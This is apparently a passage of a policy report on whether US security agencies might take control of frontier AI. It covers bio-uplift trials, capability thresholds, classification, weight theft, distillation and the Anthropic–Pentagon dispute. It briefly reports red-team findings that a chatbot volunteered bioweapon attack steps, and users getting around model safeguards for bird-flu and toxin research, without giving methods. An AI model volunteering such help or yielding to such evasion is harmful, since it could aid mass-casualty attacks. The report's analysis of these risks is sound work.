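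*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. For eight weeks they worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

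The trial can't rule out a real benefit. Only nine people finished, far fewer than the researchers had expected, so the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further through most of the steps. In an analysis they chose after seeing how few had finished, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models. The trial is weaker evidence about late-2026 models, which are several generations newer.

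More recent trials have tested planning, which is cheaper and safer to study than laboratory work. In the Amazon-led study *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with a little college science to write attack plans. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. Some AI-assisted plans contained instructions that the graders considered as good as an expert's. But the researchers confirmed a meaningful advantage over public tools only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material. A model can give expert-level advice and still add little if people can find equally good advice elsewhere.

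The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the newest trial, which compares novices using a new model, Beam, with novices using Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model that anyone can download. The study was small and its result was not statistically significant, but the choice of comparison is important because each powerful downloadable model raises the baseline for the next one. A developer could truthfully report little added risk at every release while the total help available to an amateur kept growing.

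Red-team exercises, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model, tend to produce the most alarming reports. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told the New York Times that a chatbot had volunteered steps for an attack and answered questions "that I hadn't thought to ask it" (SFist, *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons*, 2026). The companies replied that the information was already public. These exercises often have no comparison group, and an expert can recognize a good answer that a beginner would miss. But a trial of beginners may understate the danger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from a model than novices do.

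### What have the companies found?

In July 2025 OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, one level below "Critical" in its safety rules. High means the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI called the rating a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. Two months earlier, Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025), it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help.

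Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. A model reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

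In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as CB-1 and judged it short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-funded attackers. In September, Anthropic reached the same two verdicts on Mythos 5.1 in its *System Card* (2026). It found that the model had few new ideas, judged strategy poorly, and made mistakes that took expertise to catch.

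The September verdict rests on thin evidence, some of which supports the opposite conclusion. Two of the three chemistry experts thought the model about as useful as a knowledgeable colleague, while the third scored it zero. In another exercise, biologists worked with AI specialists to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the work of three teams of generalists from that of two teams with specialists in plant disease. Although the task was nominally defensive, the result is relevant because CB-2 concerns a model's ability to replace a rare specialist.

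An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. It objects that fewer than ten experts may have taken part and that Anthropic reported no independent check.

Anthropic has also changed its CB-2 threshold from AI that could "significantly help" people develop new weapons to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic concedes in its August risk report that its models may give significant help, which might have been enough to meet the old threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*) objects that the new version leaves out other ways a model could contribute to a new weapon. A government that waited for a company to announce CB-2 would be relying on a threshold that the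 company can change.

### Did any of these findings lead to control?

The ban on foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 looks at first like an exception because it came three days after Anthropic published its judgment that Mythos 5 could help well-funded attackers with biological and chemical weapons. The reported way around the model's safeguards might also have exposed dangerous biological information.

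Concern about hacking is still the more likely motive for the ban, and no public account gives biology as the reason. The day before the ban, Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, told a hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An official later confirmed to the Associated Press that the model had found flaws that quickly, but said this didn't mean it could exploit them that quickly (NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*).

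An earlier demonstration also failed to bring in security agencies. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, carried a dozen test tubes into a government building beside the White House. He told officials that the tubes held ingredients for a deadly pathogen and that a chatbot had given him the recipe, according to RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026). That October, President Biden ordered developers to report very large training runs to the Commerce Department. The reporting threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It is unclear whether the briefing influenced the order. The order gave a civilian department information but no power to stop a release, and Trump later withdrew it.

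Evidence of suspicious use has not led to national-security control either. *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. McPhillips of CNN reports that it describes five biological cases in which users got around the company's controls, including research on bird flu and on new toxins. Anthropic also found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity. The same research can serve medicine, so these were not necessarily attempts to build weapons. None of the biological cases involved Fable or Mythos models.

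Britain has responded by setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public funds and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant both to speed up medical research and to keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon.

The companies have also restricted their models, which leaves less for a government to do. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In August it relaxed the filter for everyday health and teaching questions but kept blocking work such as virology and toxicology. Vetted scientists can get a version with fewer restrictions. A private company is thus deciding who may have AI help with dangerous biology, a decision a security agency might make under degree 3.

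### What could the government classify?

"Classifying AI" can mean classifying test results, training data or a model. A company can still sell a model whose test results are classified, but not a model that is itself classified.

The kind of weapon also matters. Under a rule dating from 1946 and still in force, nuclear weapons information is secret from its creation, even if a private person works it out from public sources. In 1979 the government used this rule to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. There is no such rule for biology, and the ordinary classification rules, set out in a 2009 executive order, cover only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls.

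| What might be classified | Biology | Nuclear weapons | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results, such as a finding that a model's advice is correct | Yes, if the government ran or commissioned the test | Yes, if they reveal weapons information, whoever ran the test | Small, since it can still sell the model |
| Training data, such as unpublished experiments | Only data that the government owns, commissioned or controls | Yes, including private work on weapons design | Moderate, since it must do without the data or hire cleared staff |
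| The model itself | Only if the company built it for the government or gave up control of it | Unclear, if the model can produce a working design | Severe, since only cleared people could use it |

If a model trained on public documents worked out a correct nuclear weapon design, its answer would probably be secret by law. Officials might then argue that the model's weights contain the secret too, though no court appears to have considered the question.

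Classifying training data would have a limited effect in biology, because much of the relevant research is already in journals and the government can't withdraw it.

Some tests of AI models require secret knowledge. For example, an AI company can't easily check whether a model's answers about nuclear weapons design are right, because the correct answers are secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has staff who can check them. Its work with Anthropic grew out of red-team exercises that began in 2024, according to Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025).

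Anthropic used the agency's list of warning signs to build a filter that separates harmless conversations about nuclear topics from worrying ones. They tested the filter on more than 300 invented prompts, and the agency checked the results. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the filter was 96% accurate. In such an arrangement, officials can mark a conversation as dangerous without explaining why, so a company can benefit from secret knowledge without being given it. Anthropic continued to sell the model to the public.

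The government could also keep a model in its own secure system. In June 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment for secret nuclear data, which it set up with Amazon Web Services. If officials classified a commercial model, they would need something similar to run it.

Governments are more likely to respond to biological risks with export controls than with classification. The Dutch government applied export controls to the bird flu research, and the Commerce Department applied them to Fable 5. Export controls let a government restrict foreign users without first claiming that a private company's model is a state secret.

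### Why does hacking interest the security agencies more?

One explanation is that the United States has given up biological and chemical weapons. It renounced biological weapons decades ago and destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons in 2023. The armed forces therefore can't openly seek a model's help with making either kind, while the NSA has an obvious use for a model that hacks. Health agencies, which already oversee most biological research, also have less reason to want a model kept secret.

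The timing fits this explanation. OpenAI's High rating came nine months before Anthropic previewed Mythos but led to nothing like the June order on hacking. SFist reports that by April 2026 the Trump administration had cut some biodefense funding and left important posts empty. Nuclear weapons also fit the explanation, because the United States still has them and the NNSA was testing Anthropic's models before there was much public alarm.

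But giving up a weapon doesn't end military interest in defending against it. The Army still runs a biological defense laboratory, and Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programs. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, writes in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) that knowledge of how hostile groups seek such abilities will stay highly classified. Testing whether a model would help one of these programs might require that knowledge, so intelligence agencies have a reason to take part.

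Health agencies share responsibility with other parts of government. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra says that at NIST, which is not a health agency, she built up the government's capacity to test AI models for national security weaknesses. Civilian leadership also does not guarantee openness, because the health secretary has had the power to classify information since 2001.

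The quality of the evidence may be as important as the renunciation in explaining why the security agencies have left the matter to civilians. The NSA can watch a model find flaws in the agency's own systems within hours, whereas the best laboratory trial in biology took eight weeks and found no significant effect. Both explanations fit the agencies' behavior so far. The renunciation would look like the better one if a later trial showed that a model made beginners ten times as likely to succeed and the agencies still left the matter to civilians.

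### What would an attack or a CB-2 finding change?

Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, expects a "Mythos moment" for biology and possibly a serious bioweapon incident within the next year, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

After the anthrax letters of 2001, the government relied mostly on civilian departments. An attack planned with a company's AI might lead to a harsher response, because officials would have a specific product to blame and could shut it off. The Commerce Department could bar foreign users again, and investigators would want the attacker's conversations with the model. If the attacker had used a downloaded model, the government couldn't shut it off and might focus instead on models awaiting release. An attack by a foreign state would be most likely to bring in the armed forces, judging by how the government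 handled radio and atomic research in wartime.

A CB-2 finding might interest the intelligence agencies even without an attack, since it concerns the kind of well-funded team that a hostile government could assemble. The first step would probably be smaller than classification. Anthropic already limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, so officials could begin by asking to approve those users. Approval by a security agency would be degree 3.

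Classifying the model would shut out most of the scientists who want AI for developing drugs and vaccines. It would also provide limited protection, partly because it wouldn't cover specialized biology models, which can be much smaller than frontier models. Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research center, used two such models to design 16 working viruses that kill bacteria. These viruses don't infect people, but a government worried that similar work could produce ones that do would have to monitor university laboratories as well as the big AI companies.

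## What would the theft of model weights set off?

If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights and the theft became known, the most likely result would be security conditions on the company's staff and buildings (degree 3). No public account confirms such a theft in 2025 or 2026. Chinese companies have reportedly copied American models in another way, by training their own models on the American models' answers. The US government has responded by advising American companies and threatening Chinese ones.

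### Why would theft alarm officials?

Whoever steals a model's weights gets everything the model can do without paying to train it. In testimony to Congress from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Mahmood says that stolen weights are usable immediately, whereas engineers often need a lot of work to use stolen trade secrets such as training methods (*China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, 2026). Thieves can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the filters on the company's servers don't affect a stolen copy.

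Nobody can take back a stolen copy of the weights, so the government's response can only protect the next model. The theft would also give officials proof that the company couldn't keep its most valuable file safe.

Theft also gives security agencies work that a company can't do. A company can fix its software and watch its staff, but it can't intercept a foreign intelligence service's messages. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article from the first half of 2025, argues that companies lack the tools and legal powers to deal with such an opponent alone. Aschenbrenner gives much the same reason for a government project, and in *AI 2027* the theft brings military staff into OpenBrain.

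### From detection to control

No AI company is publicly known to have gone through the steps below, so the table is a reconstruction. In it, spies have copied the weights of Larkfield, the fictional company used earlier to illustrate the five degrees.

| Step | What happens | Could Larkfield refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning | The NSA spots Larkfield's files on a foreign network and tells the company. | Yes, it could ignore the warning. |
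| 2. Investigation | FBI agents ask for access records and interview staff. | At first, but it would have to hand over records once a judge signed a warrant. |
| 3. Government staff on site | NSA specialists join Larkfield's security team and monitor the machines that hold the weights. | Legally yes, though refusing would look reckless after a theft. |
| 4. Vetting | Engineers who handle the weights need security clearances, and some foreign staff lose access. | Only if the rule comes from a contract that Larkfield can give up. |
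| 5. Secured site | Larkfield trains its next model in a guarded building with no internet connection. | Only if the rule comes from a contract that Larkfield can give up. |

The last two steps are degree 3, and so is the third step if the specialists can set terms. Larkfield would still decide what to build and who to sell it to.

Larkfield's power to refuse depends mainly on which legal tool the government uses. The Defense Department normally requires clearances through contracts for classified work, so a company that objected to them could give up the work. In practice, it would lose that choice around the fourth step, once it depended on government money.

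Export controls could remove the choice much sooner. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. The June directive against Anthropic applied to the company's foreign employees and took effect the day it arrived. After a theft, the Commerce Department could send Larkfield a similar letter before any NSA specialist arrived.

Strict vetting could deprive American labs of many top researchers. Mahmood cites a 2022 count in which about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China. He regards them as a security risk because Chinese law requires citizens to help the intelligence services. But a lab that lost a large share of these researchers might fall behind, and officials who want to stay ahead of China would have to weigh that against the risk of another theft.

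### How well do companies protect their weights?

In 2024 the research organization RAND published a scale of five security levels. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop:

- **Level 1:** an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000.
- **Level 2:** a capable professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000.
- **Level 3:** a criminal group or a disloyal employee. RAND pictures about ten experts with several months and up to $1 million.
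- **Level 4:** a routine operation by a leading intelligence service, with about 100 experts, a year and up to $10 million.
- **Level 5:** a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

RAND thought that reaching level 5, the security needed to stop the most determined foreign intelligence services, would take years and require help from the national security agencies. A company that wanted this protection would therefore have to ask American agencies for help, even if nobody had stolen its weights.

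There is little public evidence of which security level the companies have reached. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminal groups and corporate spies, but did not claim to stop the most sophisticated insiders or states that targeted it specifically. This goal was close to level 3 but weaker against insiders.

More recent evidence is mostly opinion. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, said, "We are not able to adequately secure AI developments." Hayes quotes him in *Nvidia's Spy Scandal Exposes Leaks in America's Prized AI Secrets*, which summarizes other outlets' reporting. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, says the labs vet their staff far less than defense contractors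 do. He wants mandatory background checks and perhaps limits on hiring foreigners.

The companies do train their staff to watch for spies. OpenAI has told employees about a stranger who brought a child to a San Francisco playground to befriend one of their colleagues and ask about work. It also tells them to wipe their whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. These habits can stop careless leaks, but they wouldn't bring a company to level 4, and probably none of the leading labs has reached that level yet.

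### What has anyone taken so far?

The clearest proven theft of AI secrets was from Google. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He took more than 2,000 pages in 2022 and 2023, including details of how Google runs its AI data centers. Mahmood says that Ding intended the material to help China's national AI program. The government treated the case as one man's crime, and the conviction led to no public conditions on Google's staff or sites.

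In April 2026 a small group that was not among Anthropic's selected partners got unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview. The group said it wanted to try the model, not cause harm, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond one outside supplier's systems. The group is not reported to have copied the model's weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access, which it could not have done to a thief who had the weights.

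In October federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in a conference room. Kash Patel, the FBI director, called protecting AI secrets one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. But prosecutors charged the employee under a recording law, and his lawyer stressed that they had not accused him of stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government.

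Hayes also relays reports that outside hackers got into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts within 72 hours, and that a startup's founders breached Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. If these reports are right, both companies have weaknesses that a foreign intelligence service could also find, but the reports don't show that anyone took model weights.

Some people believe that states have already stolen model weights. Mahmood told Congress that insiders think this happens regularly, but his source is the Gladstone AI report by Harris and Harris, so his testimony adds no independent evidence. Coxon, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, says he is "90% sure" that Chinese spies work at both companies, but nobody has confirmed this.

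In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with researchers. Two senators wrote to Meta asking for an explanation, but no national-security control followed. LLaMA was much weaker than the best models of the time, and Meta later let people download LLaMA's successors.

### Copying through distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American companies object when a competitor distills their models without permission, often through fake accounts.

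Training on another model's answers produces a less complete copy than stealing its weights. The developer making the copy gets only the abilities that show up in those answers, and it still needs a good model of its own to train.

In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. By September Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story from November. The growth may reflect better detection as well as more copying.

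That month, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to Anthropic's original three. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knows about it. They also claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and K3 in July, so if the agencies are right, Moonshot used a new American model's data within weeks of its release.

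The advisory appears to contain at least one mistake. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 came out that August. Even if the advisory means later updates of DeepSeek's models, the dates don't fit. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance, which it attributes to its own changes to the model's design. China rejects the accusations and has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

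Mahmood argues that distillation may explain why Chinese models have trailed American ones by a fairly constant few months. He thinks independent research would produce a less regular gap. But a company that followed published American research with fewer chips might also trail by a steady amount, so the pattern doesn't show how much distillation matters.

### How has Washington responded?

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, took the first formal step by sending federal agencies a memo about the campaigns. InfoCom's *Η Ουάσιγκτον κατηγορεί την Κίνα για εκστρατείες κλοπής τεχνολογίας* (2026) reports that the government would tell AI companies what it knew about the copiers' tactics, help them coordinate, and look for ways to hold foreign companies accountable. The September advisory followed the same approach, with nonbinding recommendations that American companies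 detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share what they learn.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga proposed in April, would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organizations that improperly copy American models. Officials would then consider adding them to the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, the Entity List, or using emergency economic powers against them, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to pass the act in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, so it had apparently not become law by then.

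The administration could blacklist companies without the act but has been reluctant to. In June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). After K3 appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that the government should punish the fraud but not distillation itself.

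On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report which found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models, and that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models. The report recommends penalties for illicit copying and more sharing of information about threats.

Almost all of this pressure is on foreign companies, and none of it gives security agencies power over an American lab. This may be partly because the labs can do a lot to limit distillation themselves. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the labs' safeguards had helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship model and had slowed Moonshot, which turned to copying Google's and Meta's models instead. A lab whose weights were stolen would have no comparable remedy.

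### The proposal for a government test site

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed measures to prepare for theft. It wants the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and CAISI to agree on security guidelines for model weights and test them in a government facility, with help from federally funded research centers. It also recommends that intelligence agencies counter threats to AI companies and that civilian agencies help the industry defend against distillation.

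Such guidelines wouldn't give the government control, and the Institute says it wants to avoid creating regulations that officials could misuse. But at present, officials who wanted to move a lab's work to a secure site after a theft would first have to design and build one. If the facility had already been built and tested, they could make the move much sooner, and the company would have less time to object, much as the Navy's preparations sped up its takeover of radio.

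### Would anyone find out?

A theft can trigger national-security control only if someone in government learns of it. That might not happen, because copying the weights leaves the originals in place and the company's model working as before. Mahmood warns that intruders could take weights or training secrets and go unnoticed for a long time.

A company that notices a theft may keep it secret. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and saw details of how its technology worked. The public found out in July 2024, when the New York Times reported that OpenAI had told its staff but not the FBI. Secrecy may become harder if OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public, as many people expect. Listed companies in the United States must report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. But they can delay if the attorney general finds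 that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety, and the theft of a frontier model might well qualify.

Intelligence agencies also have a reason to keep a theft secret. If the NSA learned of it by reading a foreign service's messages, announcing the theft could reveal that the NSA can read them. Officials might instead ask the company privately for vetting or for staff on site. Secrecy would therefore make gradual, informal control more likely. The public anger that Aschenbrenner, and Harris and Harris, expect would arise only if someone leaked or announced the theft.

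### How long would stolen weights stay valuable?

The other doubt is whether the thieves' advantage would last long enough for officials to think drastic measures were justified. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by only about four months. If that holds, spies who stole a closed model on its release day would gain about four months over people who waited for a free download of similar quality. If the company took three months to discover the theft, only about one month of that advantage would be left.

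Other estimates put the gap higher, though they measure something different. Mahmood cites an earlier Epoch estimate that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says American systems are at least several months ahead and argues that Chinese labs stay that close partly through distillation and loopholes in export controls. Anthropic would benefit from stricter rules on its Chinese competitors, so its account warrants some caution.

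The gap between Chinese and American models may also grow. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has required licenses for certain overseas data centers that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that analysts expect the gap to widen in the near term. If they are right, stolen weights will stay valuable for longer, and China will have more reason to steal them.

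The better answer to this doubt is that the most valuable weights belong to models nobody can buy yet. The Cipher Brief makes this argument about models still in testing and models that companies build only for their own research. A rival can't distill a model without access to its answers. If spies stole a model three months before its release, and open models took another four months to match it, the thief would be seven months ahead of open models. A model that could automate AI research might be worth still more, because the thief could use it to build the next model.

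The Cipher Brief also warns that Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about these internal models than American officials do. The August framework would not prevent this, because it leaves out models still in training.

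## Do military uses of AI, or refusals to allow them, lead to control?

In 2026 the US armed forces used one of Anthropic's frontier models in wartime, and Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use. The government cut the company off and turned to its competitors. Anthropic lost most of its Pentagon business but kept control of its models. The government came closest to controlling Anthropic in June, when it banned foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A senior Pentagon official now says that the ban also followed a refusal.

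### Three ways to reach control

A country's own success with military AI can lead to government control because its armed forces come to depend on the technology. Once officers plan operations with a model, they need to know it will keep working. The company could change it, withdraw it or forbid certain uses, so the government has reason to demand guaranteed access and the power to override the company's rules.

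A rival's military success with AI could lead to government control by making the US afraid of falling behind. If China showed that AI could coordinate thousands of drones in battle, Congress would probably want a quick American response. After Sputnik, the US created new agencies and increased funding without seizing private companies, but a government that thought its AI companies were too slow or too divided might merge their work.

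A company's refusal to supply the armed forces raises the question of who decides how the military uses AI. The government can force the company to comply, take it over, ban it or buy from someone else. The government's choice depends largely on whether another company can do the job.

### What have frontier models done in US operations?

In 2024, the Defense Department began using Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations, according to a court order quoted in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Anthropic was the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses there (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026).

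In January 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the leader of Venezuela. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* says Al Jazeera reported that the operation used Claude. It is unclear from this secondhand account whether Claude helped plan the raid or only summarized documents.

The evidence is better for the war with Iran, which was underway by early March. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations there even after its talks with the company collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). For strikes in Iran, American forces also used the Maven Smart System, a command and targeting platform owned by the data company Palantir. Toh and Mullins write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that the platform's tools include language models from Anthropic and OpenAI.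 A frontier model may therefore have helped to choose targets, but these accounts don't show what it contributed to any particular strike.

AI use has also spread through the Pentagon's offices. In autumn 2026 its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that about 1.7 million of its 3.5 million staff use AI, up from 80,000 a year earlier (Infobae, *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios*, 2026). Most of this use is probably for routine paperwork, but it makes the department more dependent on its AI suppliers.

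None of this shows that a military success led to a step towards control. The Pentagon adopted a new AI strategy in the same month as the Maduro raid, but the strategy doesn't mention the raid.

### Did a Chinese demonstration change US policy?

There is no public sign that a Chinese military use of AI led to control. The January strategy describes military AI as a race, and a presidential directive of 5 June mentions competitors who use autonomous technologies with little human oversight. Neither document names a Chinese weapon, exercise or operation. Both provide for classified annexes, so officials may have had a specific event in mind that they didn't want to disclose.

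In October, Michael said he was troubled that Chinese open models were becoming dominant in the United States, because the Chinese government controls the companies behind them, according to SBS's *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것"*. His concern was not about a military demonstration. Rivalry with China was a pressure throughout the year, but nothing published so far points to a Sputnik-like Chinese demonstration.

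### How the dispute with Anthropic began

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the Department of War's AI strategy in a memo dated 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications," and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

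Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses:

- **Fully autonomous weapons**, which select and attack targets without a person involved. Amodei accepted that such weapons might one day be vital, but said today's models were too unreliable and could endanger both soldiers and civilians.
- **Mass domestic surveillance.** He supported lawful spying on foreign targets. His concern was that AI could combine scattered records into a detailed picture of any American's life.

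On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei wrote that the department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" (a supplier whose products could endanger military systems), and to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic remove the safeguards. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

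Using the Defense Production Act this way would have been degree 4 on the five-degree scale, because the government would have been telling a company how to build its product. The act clearly lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other work, but it is less clear that he could use it to make a company change a model's behavior.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Hegseth also barred defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The formal letter that reached Anthropic on 4 March was narrower. Anthropic read it as allowing contractors to keep using Claude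 outside their Pentagon work (Amodei, *Where things stand with the Department of War*, 2026). On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Why did two courts disagree?

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in San Francisco and lost in Washington.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
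|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures for the time being | 8 April: three judges declined to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No, though the dissenting judge thought so |
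| What the Pentagon may do | Choose another supplier, but not punish Anthropic for its speech | Keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it |

Lin found that the government retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. An internal Pentagon memo had raised the company's risk level because of its dealings with the press, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Lin also found that the department misunderstood how Anthropic's technology works and gave the company no chance to correct the mistake. Anthropic won four of its five claims.

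The Washington judges asked only whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable. They relied on Claude's refusal to help some government researchers with their questions and on Anthropic's statement that a potential military operation would break its terms, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The majority didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions. It held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

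On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. Two days later Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk.

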